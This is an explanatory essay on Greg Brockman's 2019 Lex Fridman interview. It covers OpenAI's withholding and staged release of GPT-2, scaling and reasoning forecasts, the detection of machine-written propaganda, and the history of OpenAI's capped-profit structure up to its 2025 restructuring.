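# Greg Brockman's 2019 interview with Lex Fridman on GPT-2, the capped-profit company and OpenAI's mission

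## What was the interview, and what did Brockman assume about AI?

Lex Fridman Podcast's *Greg Brockman* (2019) is an 85-minute interview about artificial intelligence. Lex Fridman, a research scientist at MIT, published it on 3 April 2019 as episode 17 of what he then called the Artificial Intelligence Podcast. Brockman was a co-founder and the chief technology officer (CTO) of OpenAI, a San Francisco laboratory of about 100 people. Seven weeks before the episode came out, OpenAI had announced GPT-2, a text-writing system, and declined to publish it in full. Four weeks after that, it had announced a new company to raise money from investors. Brockman spent much of the conversation explaining both decisions. The transcript is machine-made, with a timestamp on every line and a fair number of mishearings, such as "Asa Geismov" for Isaac Asimov.

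Brockman dropped out of college in 2010 to join the payments company Stripe, became its CTO, and left in 2015 to help start OpenAI, according to technology analyst Ben Thompson's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026). He is now OpenAI's president, and his authority has grown a good deal in 2026. He took charge of the ChatGPT product business in July, according to PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026). In late August, the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relayed The Verge's assessment that Sam Altman remained chief executive while Brockman ran the company day to day. The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity* reports that Brockman phoned the chief revenue officer in August to tell her that her time at OpenAI was ending.

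In 2019 Brockman was involved in everything he defended in the interview. He chaired the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, signed the announcement of the capped-profit company with Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and gave feedback on a draft of the GPT-2 announcement. The interview is good evidence of what OpenAI's leaders believed that spring, but much weaker evidence that those beliefs were correct.

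### OpenAI in the spring of 2019

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reprinted the founding announcement, in which Brockman and Sutskever described research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Brockman told Fridman that the founders had spent a dinner in July 2015 discussing whether they were too late to start a lab (25:05). Many of the best researchers already worked for large technology companies, and a new lab would never match those companies' resources. The founders concluded that starting one "wasn't obviously impossible" (25:55).

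Their goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone. In 2018 it set out its principles in the OpenAI Charter, which Brockman called its foundational document (27:25). It announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 and OpenAI LP on 11 March. OpenAI LP was a limited partnership that the nonprofit controlled and that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) gave the cost of computing as a main reason for creating it. The most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, and the lab expected to spend billions of dollars on computers and staff.

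### Language models and their weights

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that predicts how a text goes on. Given a run of words, it assigns a probability to every candidate for the next one. In symbols, it computes p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁), the chance of word number t given all the words before it. To write, the program picks a likely word, adds it to the text, and runs again on the longer text. (Strictly speaking the units are tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words.)

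The predictions become good through training. The program starts with random numbers and guesses the next word of a real passage. An automatic procedure then adjusts each number slightly to make the right word more probable. After many repetitions, the numbers capture grammar, a lot of facts and many habits of style. These numbers are the model's parameters, or weights, and GPT-2 has 1.5 billion of them. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) says the training text was 40 gigabytes from 8 million web pages, chosen because users of the forum Reddit had linked to them and other users had approved of the links.

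Anyone with a copy of the file containing a model's weights can run the model or train it further for their own purposes without asking the maker, and the maker cannot take the copy back. OpenAI published a technical paper on GPT-2 and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the weights of the large one.

### "Initial conditions"

Early in his interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Brockman argued that nobody can hope to create something that no one else ever would, because everyone builds on the same earlier work. He pointed out that two people invented the telephone on the same day, and said that without Einstein, someone else would have found relativity, perhaps 20 years later (5:25). He thought the "only real degree of freedom" (6:19) was to set a technology's initial conditions. His example was the internet, which beat rival networks and, he said, kept the open, academic character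 of its makers for about 40 years. Fridman added the example of Wikipedia, which chose not to carry advertising.

Brockman himself raised the puzzle of how OpenAI could talk about the risks of AGI and still try to build it (12:48). The theory of invention is the most natural answer. If AGI is coming no matter who builds it, a worried lab that stays out doesn't prevent it and only lets somebody else set the initial conditions.

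The theory's two halves need separate evidence. The evidence for simultaneous invention is good. The telephone also supports the other half, more than Brockman suggested. Alexander Graham Bell's and Elisha Gray's papers reached the US patent office on the same day in 1876, and a lead of hours gave Bell the patent and his company a legal monopoly until the 1890s. The internet is a weaker example. It is a single case, picked because its openness lasted, and Brockman granted that things might now be shifting in a different direction (6:46).

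One difficulty with the argument is that Brockman treated a change in the timeline as minor, even though his own figure for relativity was 20 years. For a lab that wants safety research to keep up with capabilities, 20 extra years might matter more than any initial condition it could set. Brockman did not discuss this with Fridman.

### Bigger models, and sooner than expected

Brockman would not put a date on AGI, but he expected it "certainly within our lifetimes" and possibly much sooner than people thought (22:59). He based this on the history of neural networks, which include GPT-2. When the perceptron, an early neural network, appeared in the late 1950s, the press predicted that such machines would one day recognise people and translate speech. Critics spent ten years discrediting the approach, and it lost its funding. Brockman had always heard that a new training algorithm, backpropagation,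 caused the revival of the 1980s, but he had come to credit larger and more widely available computers (20:53). By 2012 much the same simple idea, run on far bigger machines, had become the best way to solve many problems. He thought the field had drawn the wrong lesson from its failures and had almost stopped "daring to dream" (19:57).

Brockman was impressed that a handful of current neural network tools covered speech, translation and games, outperformed methods built by hand over decades, and kept improving with more computing power and data (21:44). He added that there were "clearly missing pieces" (22:35), including reasoning.

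GPT-2 was the latest evidence that larger models trained on more data perform better. It was a scaled-up version of the original GPT of June 2018, with more than ten times the parameters and training data, and it wrote coherent prose where the older model mostly had not. OpenAI also tested it on the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which a system must use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. GPT-2 scored 70.7% without any training for the test, compared with the previous record of 63.7% and human scores above 92%. It was still far behind specialised systems at translation and summarising.

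His other example was Dota 2, a team video game. OpenAI had taken PPO, a method of learning by trial and error devised by its researcher John Schulman, and run it at roughly a thousand times the scale of his tests. The system used about 100,000 processor cores and played hundreds of years of games against itself each day. It learned to plan over long stretches of a match. Brockman recalled Schulman's reaction as "I didn't think it could do that" (1:08:42). The system also coped with human opponents, whose style of play it had never met in training. It lost both its games against top professional teams in 2018, but two weeks later a newer version was beating the version that had lost 80% of the time (1:14:25). On 13 April 2019, ten days after the episode came out, the system beat the reigning world champions.

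Two successes from one laboratory do not establish a general rule, and Dota has a perfect simulator to practise in, which most problems lack. But Brockman said he would next scale language models up a hundredfold or a thousandfold and "see what happens" (1:19:14). OpenAI did so with GPT-3 in 2020, which had 175 billion parameters and could pick up many new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, something GPT-2 could rarely do.

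Fridman asked Brockman about "The Bitter Lesson", an essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that general methods exploiting computation win in the end. Brockman also preferred methods that scale, but he rejected the reading that "compute is all that matters" (1:02:36). OpenAI's belief in scale meant that its next models would cost more than a nonprofit could raise and that nobody could predict what they would be able to do.

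### The forecast about reasoning

Fridman asked whether reasoning could emerge just from making language models much larger. Brockman thought it unlikely, at least "in the full fledged way" (59:34). Using a programming term, he said the "type signature" was a little wrong, meaning roughly that the system's basic design didn't suit the task. A person can get a better answer to a hard problem by thinking longer, but GPT-2 makes one pass through its network for each word, and each pass takes about the same amount of arithmetic however hard the problem is. That amount is about 3 billion operations, by a common rule of thumb of two per parameter.

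Brockman then partly corrected himself. He noted that the model writes symbol by symbol, so it makes many passes, and said that perhaps it could generate "a whole sequence of thoughts" and keep only the last bit (1:00:22). This might help because, with 1,000 words of working before the answer, GPT-2 would perform about 3 trillion operations instead of 3 billion, and each step could use the results of earlier steps, which would be part of the text it reads. Brockman did not commit himself on whether such a small change would be enough, and said it might take many ideas and many decades (1:01:03).

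Brockman and Sutskever were just starting a Reasoning Team (1:17:27), and he expected little from it in 2019. When Fridman asked what result would impress him, he answered "Theorem proving" (1:18:02), and said he saw programming and the security analysis of code as similar problems. Fridman joked that the team might prove that P equals NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

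Today's reasoning models work much as he sketched. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, writes a long chain of intermediate steps, keeps most of it from the user, and does better the longer it works. His sketch left out the training. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error approach of the Dota project, to make useful chains of steps more likely. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The LessWrong writer djbinder, in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. P versus NP was still open when Quanta Magazine published *Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture*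 that month. Brockman deserves credit for describing the mechanism and for naming theorem proving as a meaningful test. His forecast of the timing ranged from a small tweak to many decades of work, so it could hardly have been wrong. His doubt about scale alone is also hard to judge, because the models that now prove theorems differ from GPT-2 in both size and training.

### Capabilities, safety and policy

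When Fridman asked how hard it would be to keep AI on a good course, Brockman described OpenAI's three arms (13:20). One worked on capabilities, meaning what the systems can do. Another worked on safety, the technical means of keeping them in line with human values. The third worked on policy, including whose values those should be.

Brockman said many people thought the safety problem was hopeless because nobody can write down what humans want. He replied that nobody can write down the rules for telling a cat from a dog in a photograph either, yet neural networks learn to do it from examples. OpenAI had proof-of-concept systems that learned human preferences from data in the same way. Learning from people's ratings later became a standard step in training chatbots, including ChatGPT, so the approach was workable. However, the analogy is looser than he made it sound. People agree on which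 pictures show cats, but a rating records what one person approved of at the time, and that person may be wrong or easily flattered. Brockman also compared the problem to raising a child, and said that a baby can grow up to be "an evil person or a great person" (15:08).

Brockman thought that people neglected policy the most. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that if the safety work succeeds and a very powerful system does whatever its operator wants, the most important question is "who's the operator, what do they want" (16:34), and how that will affect everyone else, though he had no ready answer.

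Brockman had to defend three of OpenAI's decisions: withholding the full GPT-2 for fear of misuse, creating a company that capped what investors could earn, and promising to put its mission above its own success, even if that meant helping another project reach AGI first.

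## Why did OpenAI hold back GPT-2, and did the reasoning hold?

In February 2019 OpenAI said it was withholding the full GPT-2 because people might use large language models "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It also withheld two middle-sized versions, the training data and the training code. In the interview, Brockman was fairly relaxed about GPT-2 itself and focused most of his argument on later models.

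### The argument

Brockman told Fridman that GPT-2's predecessor was "a good academic toy" (46:12), and that the benefit of letting people play with it far outweighed any harm. But OpenAI was about to make its models much larger and couldn't predict the results. He asked Fridman to imagine "GPT-20", which would have serious capabilities. He said a lab has to start thinking about safety before it publishes at some point between the toy and GPT-20 (46:41).

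Brockman said OpenAI "could have gone either way" on holding back GPT-2 (46:48). Its staff had listed the pros and cons, and neither clearly outweighed the other. In such a case, he said, "you should probably default to caution" (47:17).

Brockman's last argument was that AI researchers needed practice at holding models back for safety. They had no custom of doing so, and they would soon build models that nobody would want to "release into the wild" (47:36). Computer security had taken a long time to develop responsible disclosure, in which someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the company and goes public if the company fails to act in time. Brockman wanted AI researchers to begin building a similar custom early, with GPT-2 as a "test case" (47:39). He conceded that OpenAI could perhaps have waited until GPT-3 (48:51).

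The harms Brockman had in mind were fake news and abusive posts on any topic, generated by GPT-2. The model had learned from a good deal of biased and offensive writing, and people had already used the small version to produce fake statements attributed to politicians. The benefits he named were mostly creative, such as helping science fiction authors find ideas. The February announcement also listed phishing and impersonation as harms, and writing assistants, translation and speech recognition as benefits.

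### From doubt to delay

Brockman's weakest argument was that public disagreement showed OpenAI was right to withhold the model. Some people said OpenAI should obviously have released it, and others said it obviously should not. He thought this "almost definitionally means that holding it back was the correct decision" (47:08). That doesn't follow, because two groups can disagree when one of them is wrong. The reactions also came after the decision, so they can't have been a reason for it. And the disagreement equally shows that withholding wasn't obviously beneficial, so without a further premise, his reasoning would also support caution about withholding.

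The missing premise is that release is irreversible, whereas a lab that waits can still publish next month. How much this is worth depends on a few quantities. Suppose there is a probability p that releasing a model would do serious harm, of size H. If the lab waits, it has a chance q of discovering the danger in time, and a chance r that somebody else releases an equivalent model in the meantime. Waiting then prevents an expected harm of

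p × q × (1 − r) × H

and it is worthwhile if this exceeds D, the cost of the delay. If outsiders are certain to copy the model, or if nobody learns anything during the wait, then waiting achieves nothing, however large H may be.

Brockman talked mainly about p and H, while the critics of 2019 mostly disputed r and D. Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher, accepted that fake text was a risk, and had trained networks to fabricate product reviews in 2015. But in a critique carried by Zeus News, he called GPT-2 an ordinary advance that any of dozens of good labs might make within a month or two, and he couldn't see what withholding it achieved. Anima Anandkumar, another prominent researcher, accused OpenAI of using the danger as clickbait. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied that the company was worried about impersonation and fabricated news. Lipton thought there could be some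 truth on both sides.

The press campaign made the charge easier to believe. According to The Next Web, OpenAI had briefed selected journalists under an embargo, so the alarming stories all appeared on the same day. If a lab warns about a model that turns out to be fairly harmless, people will take its next warning less seriously. The other main drawback of holding back GPT-2 was that outside researchers couldn't examine the full model's biases or learn to detect its output unless OpenAI chose them as partners. Not every academic objected, though. Ryan Lowe of McGill University, whom Changelog quoted in *A response to OpenAI's new dangerous text generator*, wanted the field to "start talking openly about our standards for ethical research release", which was close to what OpenAI had asked for.

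OpenAI had conceded in February that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to gain time for discussion. Brockman's theory of invention makes this problem worse, because it implies that withholding a model can only cause a delay. His best answer is probably that publication norms are among the "initial conditions" he wanted to set. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) similarly argues that researchers shouldn't excuse a risky publication by saying that somebody else will publish anyway, but should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

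### Where the security analogy breaks down

Shevlane and Dafoe, then both at Oxford, also examined the comparison with computer security. (Dafoe had commented on a draft of OpenAI's announcement.) They argued that publishing a software flaw often helps defenders, because programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to everybody. Attackers might well have found the flaw by themselves.

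None of this applies straightforwardly to GPT-2. A lab with a text generator has no vendor to warn, and the weakness it exposes is people's tendency to trust fluent writing. Shevlane and Dafoe gave the example of criminals imitating a chief executive's voice over the phone. Nobody can patch the habit of recognising people by their voices, and it is too useful to give up. They tentatively concluded that publishing would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in software.

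Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis supports Brockman's caution but undermines his choice of responsible disclosure as the precedent for it. Responsible disclosure ends in publication, usually soon. Aaron Gokaslan, one of two master's students at Brown University who copied GPT-2, made this point to Shevlane and Dafoe. Security researchers often wait only about a month, and OpenAI was taking several.

### Nine months of waiting

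OpenAI introduced the phrase "staged release" in a May update, a month after the interview. Its February announcement didn't use the phrase and promised only to discuss the company's strategy again in six months, so Brockman was defending a decision to withhold the full model with no published schedule for releasing it. Later that year, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's full report on the episode, described the February decision as the first stage.

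| Version (parameters) | Release in 2019 | Credibility score out of 10 | Accuracy of a simple detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 124 million | February | – | 88% |
| 355 million | May | 6.07 | – |
| 774 million | August | 6.72 | – |
| 1.5 billion | November | 6.91 | 74% |

(OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

The credibility scores come from Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University. In their first study, GPT-2 continued the opening paragraphs of a real *New York Times* article, and a person picked the most readable results. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers found such articles credible, compared with 83% for real *Times* articles. For the scores in the table, Kreps and McCain used an automatic filter instead of a person, which is closer to how a spammer would work. Many readers noticed errors in the generated articles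 but explained them away.

OpenAI took the small gap between the two largest models as a reason to release the last one in November. That reasoning is sensible for a single step but has a weakness as a general policy. If a lab compares each model only with the one it has just released, every step can look small, and the lab may never ask whether the total increase was safe. The score rose by 0.84 over the wider range from 355 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

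Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist texts, and the resulting models wrote consistent propaganda for each ideology, which showed that misuse was possible. OpenAI's staff watched websites and forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns to see whether anyone was attempting it. Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing misuse, mostly with little technical understanding, but no code and no large-scale abuse. They attributed the discussions, which had declined by mid-May, to press coverage of the February announcement, so the warning itself seems to have interested some people in misusing the model. Several governments had experimented with GPT-2, and Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they could see little of what governments and skilled criminals were doing.

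By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced the model, and Nvidia had trained one with 8.3 billion parameters. The Brown students published their copy that month, partly to show how easy it was to make. By November Solaiman and colleagues accepted that secrecy was no longer workable, since motivated people could replicate the results anyway. Still, some others began to follow the custom Brockman had hoped for. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, made a copy and announced that he would publish it, but changed his mind after talking to researchers. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington staged the release of their own fake-news generator, Grover, and Hugging Face held back some of its models.

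Staged release was fragile. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI began releasing its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages in 2022, and someone leaked the weights 12 days after the first stage.

r was high for capable groups and lower for people who could run a model but couldn't build one. D was modest, since most of the delay lasted nine months or less. As for q, the wait produced useful measurements but nothing that changed OpenAI's plan. It is hard to show either that the decision was a mistake or that it prevented any harm.

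### Machine-written propaganda and the "losing battle"

Fridman also asked Brockman about a future in which clever bots flood social media. Brockman replied that telling robots from humans is "a losing battle" (51:48). He said CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out, had become so hard that he could barely solve them. Researchers had used statistics to identify millions of automatically generated comments sent to the US communications regulator, but he expected such methods to stop working. He suggested checking where content comes from, through verified identities and reputation networks, though he saw that this threatened privacy and anonymity. He wanted to "draw hard lines" (57:14) against AI systems that deceive people about what they are.

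OpenAI's tests in 2019 partly supported him. The simple detector in the table compared the words and word pairs in a text, and guessing would have scored 50%. It did much better, at 93% to 97%, when GPT-2 chose only among the 40 most likely words at each step, but an adversary could remove that limit. A stronger detector, built on another language model, reached about 95% on the full GPT-2. Even at that accuracy, most of the posts it flagged could be human. If a platform had a million posts, 1% of them machine-written, a detector that was right 95% of the time about both kinds would catch 9,500 machine posts and wrongly flag 49,500 human ones. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need 99.9% accuracy or better.

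Later evidence is more mixed than "losing battle" implies. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025), people chatted for five minutes with a human and a program, then said which was which. They picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it had been told to adopt a human persona. But *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas (2025), found that the best commercial detector made very few errors on medium and long passages. Investigators can also judge an account instead of a single post. The Middlebury group noticed in 2019 that Grover's detector caught only a small share of the fakes but almost never flagged human writing, so even one or two flagged posts in a hundred were reasonable grounds to suspect the account.

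Since 2020 OpenAI has had another method, because it runs its models on its own computers and can see what customers ask for. OpenAI reported in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that it had stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3. It had focused its defences on political disinformation, but it also found a lot of misuse it hadn't expected, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. It had limited the length of GPT-3's answers to hinder fake articles, but found this made little difference.

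State-linked propagandists did later turn up in large numbers. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two groups of accounts, probably from China. Its *June 2026 Threat Report* described operators who invented American and Chinese immigrant personas and asked ChatGPT for code to automate their logins. In August, OpenAI banned Russian accounts that were promoting a self-described expert institute (*Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*).

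The most serious cases appeared in October in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. OpenAI rates the impact of such campaigns from 1 to 6, and few score above 2. Johnson reported in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) that OpenAI gave a Russian campaign in Latin America a 5 and an Iranian campaign a 4. The Russians circulated a fake recording of a Bolivian water company employee saying the government was about to cut off La Paz's water, and the government had to deny the claim. The Iranians invented at least seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets.

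Brockman was right to worry that people would use language models for propaganda, as these campaigns show, but mass-produced text wasn't what made the campaigns effective. Unwitting local employees wrote most of what the Russians' fake research centre published. The Iranians generated social media comments in bulk, but hardly anybody responded, as Antoniuk noted in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI was struck by how closely both operations resembled those from before AI. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025) described a similar pattern, with attackers adding AI to the tools they already used.

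The Russians also gave themselves away by using ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses about wages, hiring and firing, according to Huo (2026) in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*. No text detector could have revealed this, but OpenAI could read the updates because the Russians were using its service. OpenAI can't see what people do with open-weight models on their own machines, so its reports can't show how much propaganda comes from those models.

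### Who gets the weights

OpenAI never published GPT-3's weights. From June 2020 it let selected developers, and later the public, send requests to the model through an interface. This let OpenAI watch for abuse, cut people off, and charge for use. The Middlebury researchers tested GPT-3 through this interface. *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020) warns that without safeguards, extremists could probably weaponise the model with little experimentation.

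When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it stopped publishing even the model's size and training method. The technical report cited both competition and safety. Brockman had cited only safety in 2019, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each reason influenced the decision. Sutskever told The Verge that month that OpenAI's earlier openness had been a mistake: "Flat out, we were wrong." He expected AGI to be so powerful that giving it away would make no sense.

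Altman partly reversed this in January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open-weight reasoning model. Answering questions on Reddit, he wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, but added that not all his colleagues agreed. That August, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It had postponed them to run extra safety tests because, Altman said, weights can't be recalled once they are released.

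The tests were much better suited to an irreversible decision than those of 2019. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed that somebody would remove the safeguards, so they trained the larger model to be as capable as possible at hacking and, with access to a web browser, at dangerous biology. It still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the company's threshold for high risk, and it added little to what other open-weight models could already do. In the terms used above, they estimated H directly and took account of r.

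OpenAI and Anthropic have both kept the weights of their strongest models private and given access in stages. In April 2026 OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version more willing to help with security work, only to vetted defenders. By November it required one review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before public release, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to selected companies and maintainers of important software so they could fix their own systems before attackers had similar tools. Brockman's analogy with responsible disclosure fits this case far better than it fitted GPT-2, because the people who received early access could write patches.

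## How was the capped-profit company meant to protect the mission, and what replaced it?

Brockman said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that OpenAI had realised about two years earlier that building AGI would take "many billions of dollars" (29:00). To raise the money without giving up the mission, its leaders looked at every legal structure they could find but thought none was quite right (29:08). They spent about a year writing the Charter, then designed a company to fit it.

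Fridman didn't see why profit should stop a company from doing good. Brockman mostly agreed. He said it is much easier to name for-profits that have had a huge impact than nonprofits that have, because companies sustain themselves and build on their own momentum (34:18). But they do damage when society sets the guardrails badly, he said, as with loggers in the rainforest. He thought getting good results from a company was "very similar" to getting them from an AGI (35:11), since both are partly autonomous and more powerful than any human. He said OpenAI was "picking a road in between" (35:47) because too little happened in nonprofits and too much in for-profits.

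OpenAI capped what investors could earn, gave the company a "fiduciary duty to the charter" (36:49) instead of the usual duty to shareholders, and left the final say to the nonprofit's board. The cap determined who would get the money if OpenAI succeeded spectacularly. It did little to restrain the company before then, because investors far below the cap want profit as much as any other investors. OpenAI relied on the duty and the board for that restraint.

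### The cap and the voting rules

Under the March 2019 terms, each investor or employee negotiated a cap on returns, and OpenAI set it at 100 times the investment for the first round. It expected lower multiples in later rounds, when the risk would be smaller. TechCrunch gave the example of an investor who put in $10 million and could receive at most $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits came to $3 billion, the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion, but if it came to $400 million, the investor would keep it all.

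Everyone who invested or took a job signed an agreement that the Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake as a result. Large purple boxes at the start of the paperwork drew attention to this. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake in the company at any time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including every decision to pay investors. Employees held three of the eight board seats. OpenAI did not explain how the rule on stakes applied to Reid Hoffman, a director whose charitable foundation was one of the first investors.

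Critics objected that 100 times was hardly a limit. TechCrunch wrote that a cap of 10 or 20 times would still have allowed huge returns. The day after the announcement, the machine learning researcher Alex Irpan, in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, recorded the worry that nothing obvious would stop OpenAI from later raising the cap to 1,000 times, since it had already changed its structure once. Irpan was fairly sympathetic to the company. He thought that anyone who believed AGI might come soon would find the plan sensible, and that many critics understood the argument but didn't think OpenAI believed it.

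The worry about the cap was reasonable. According to press reports in 2023, OpenAI had changed its terms so that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would reach 1,000 times in just under 13 years.

### Would the cap have made a difference?

The first round raised over $100 million, according to OpenAI (2024). If it was exactly $100 million, the cap would limit those investors to $10 billion in total. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reports a company valuation of $1.25 trillion in November 2026. At that valuation, the first investors would exceed their cap if together they still held more than 0.8% of OpenAI.

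Whether they would have held that much depends on what they paid and on dilution, which shrinks each holder's stake as a company issues new shares. OpenAI's 2019 announcement gave no valuation, so these figures are only illustrative. If the company was worth $2 billion after the first round, $100 million bought 5% of it. If later rounds diluted that stake by four-fifths, the investors would have 1% left, worth $12.5 billion, or 125 times what they put in. The nonprofit would have a claim to the $2.5 billion above the cap. If the company was worth $4 billion in 2019, the multiple would be about 63 and the cap would have no effect.

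A lab with 100 staff and no products was probably worth closer to $2 billion than $4 billion, or even less, so the cap would probably have affected the first investors by late 2026. This compares the value of shares on paper with a cap that applied to actual payouts, and a share price can fall. The price also reflects that today's shares have no cap. When OpenAI abolished the cap in October 2025, the company was worth about $500 billion, and the same 1% would have been worth only 50 times the investment.

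Brockman also claimed that if OpenAI built AGI, the capped returns would be "a small fraction of the value we create" (36:12), and that investors and employees would do about as well as those of a fairly successful startup. For the first round this looks right, since $10 billion is less than 1% of $1.25 trillion. But the total owed to investors grows with the amount OpenAI raises. In 2019 OpenAI estimated that AGI would take about $10 billion. In a May 2025 letter (OpenAI, 2025), Altman wrote that the company needed hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually need trillions. If investors put in $300 billion with a cap of just 10 times their investment, they could claim $3 trillion, more than twice what OpenAI was worth in November 2026. For that to be a tenth of the total, OpenAI would have to earn $30 trillion for its owners.

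"Value" also overstates what the nonprofit could receive, because only profits can go to it, and most of the benefit people get from a new medicine or a free chatbot may never appear in OpenAI's accounts. Brockman's claim could still come true, but that would now take a much bigger success than it did in 2019.

### November 2023

The board faced its hardest test on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with the directors. It also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned the same day. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to both men and any colleagues who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned, including Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. Altman and Brockman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed Altman left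 the board.

Some people see this as evidence that the nonprofit was in control. The directors removed Altman as head of one of the world's most valuable startups without asking its investors, who had no vote. Some investors considered suing, but no court reversed the decision. The outgoing directors also got an outside investigation and a new board, which Altman did not join until the following March.

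The other reading, which fits the outcome better, is that the board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but couldn't enforce the dismissal. Brockman had noticed this weakness in 2019, when he said that the employees were in some ways "the most empowered ones" because they had the "keys to the technical kingdom" (38:34). He expected OpenAI to hire people who would put the Charter ahead of their own interests. In 2023 the dismissal put a large upcoming sale of employees' shares at risk, but many employees also thought the board had made a bad decision and explained it poorly. We can't tell from their letter which mattered more.

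The law firm that investigated Altman's firing found that the board had acted within its discretion and had fired him because it lost trust in him, not over product safety or finances. The firing was therefore not a clean test of profit against mission, and it is still unknown how the board would have fared if it had stopped a profitable but dangerous release and explained why.

### The plan to give up control

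In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the company into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The PBC would run the business, and the nonprofit would own some of its shares and spend the proceeds on charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. OpenAI's main reason was that it now needed more money than investors would provide without ordinary shares. It also complained that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people financing the mission. In 2019 Brockman had presented that restriction as an advantage.

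Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, had allowed public benefit corporations (PBCs) since 2013, so they were already an option when Brockman said that no structure was quite right. His claim was reasonable, because a PBC has to balance its purpose against profit, and OpenAI wanted its purpose to take priority. By 2024, OpenAI was willing to balance the two.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024) reports that Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's work on AI policy, saw "red flags" in the proposal. He feared that a rich nonprofit on the side would leave the public benefit corporation free to become a normal company. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had already opened a review in October. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the people a charity is supposed to benefit, which for OpenAI means all of humanity.

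OpenAI backed down in May 2025, after talks with Jennings and her Californian colleague Rob Bonta, and agreed that the nonprofit would keep control of the PBC. It would still remove the cap. Altman wrote that the cap had made sense when "there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not with many strong companies. This argument is weak because competition makes enormous profits less likely, so a cap would cost investors less, and it would still protect the public if one company did pull ahead. The need to attract investors explains the decision better.

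### The 2025 settlement

OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the company became OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the shareholdings at that date: the Foundation held 26%, worth about $130 billion, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

| | OpenAI LP, 2019 | OpenAI Group PBC, since October 2025 |
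| --- | --- | --- |
| Cap | 100 times the investment for the first round, with lower multiples expected later | None |
| Duty | The Charter comes before investors' returns | The mission alone counts on safety and security; elsewhere directors balance it against other interests |
| Control | The nonprofit's board governs the company | The Foundation appoints the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop releases |
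| Surplus | The nonprofit gets everything above the caps | All shareholders gain in proportion to their shares; the Foundation also has a warrant |

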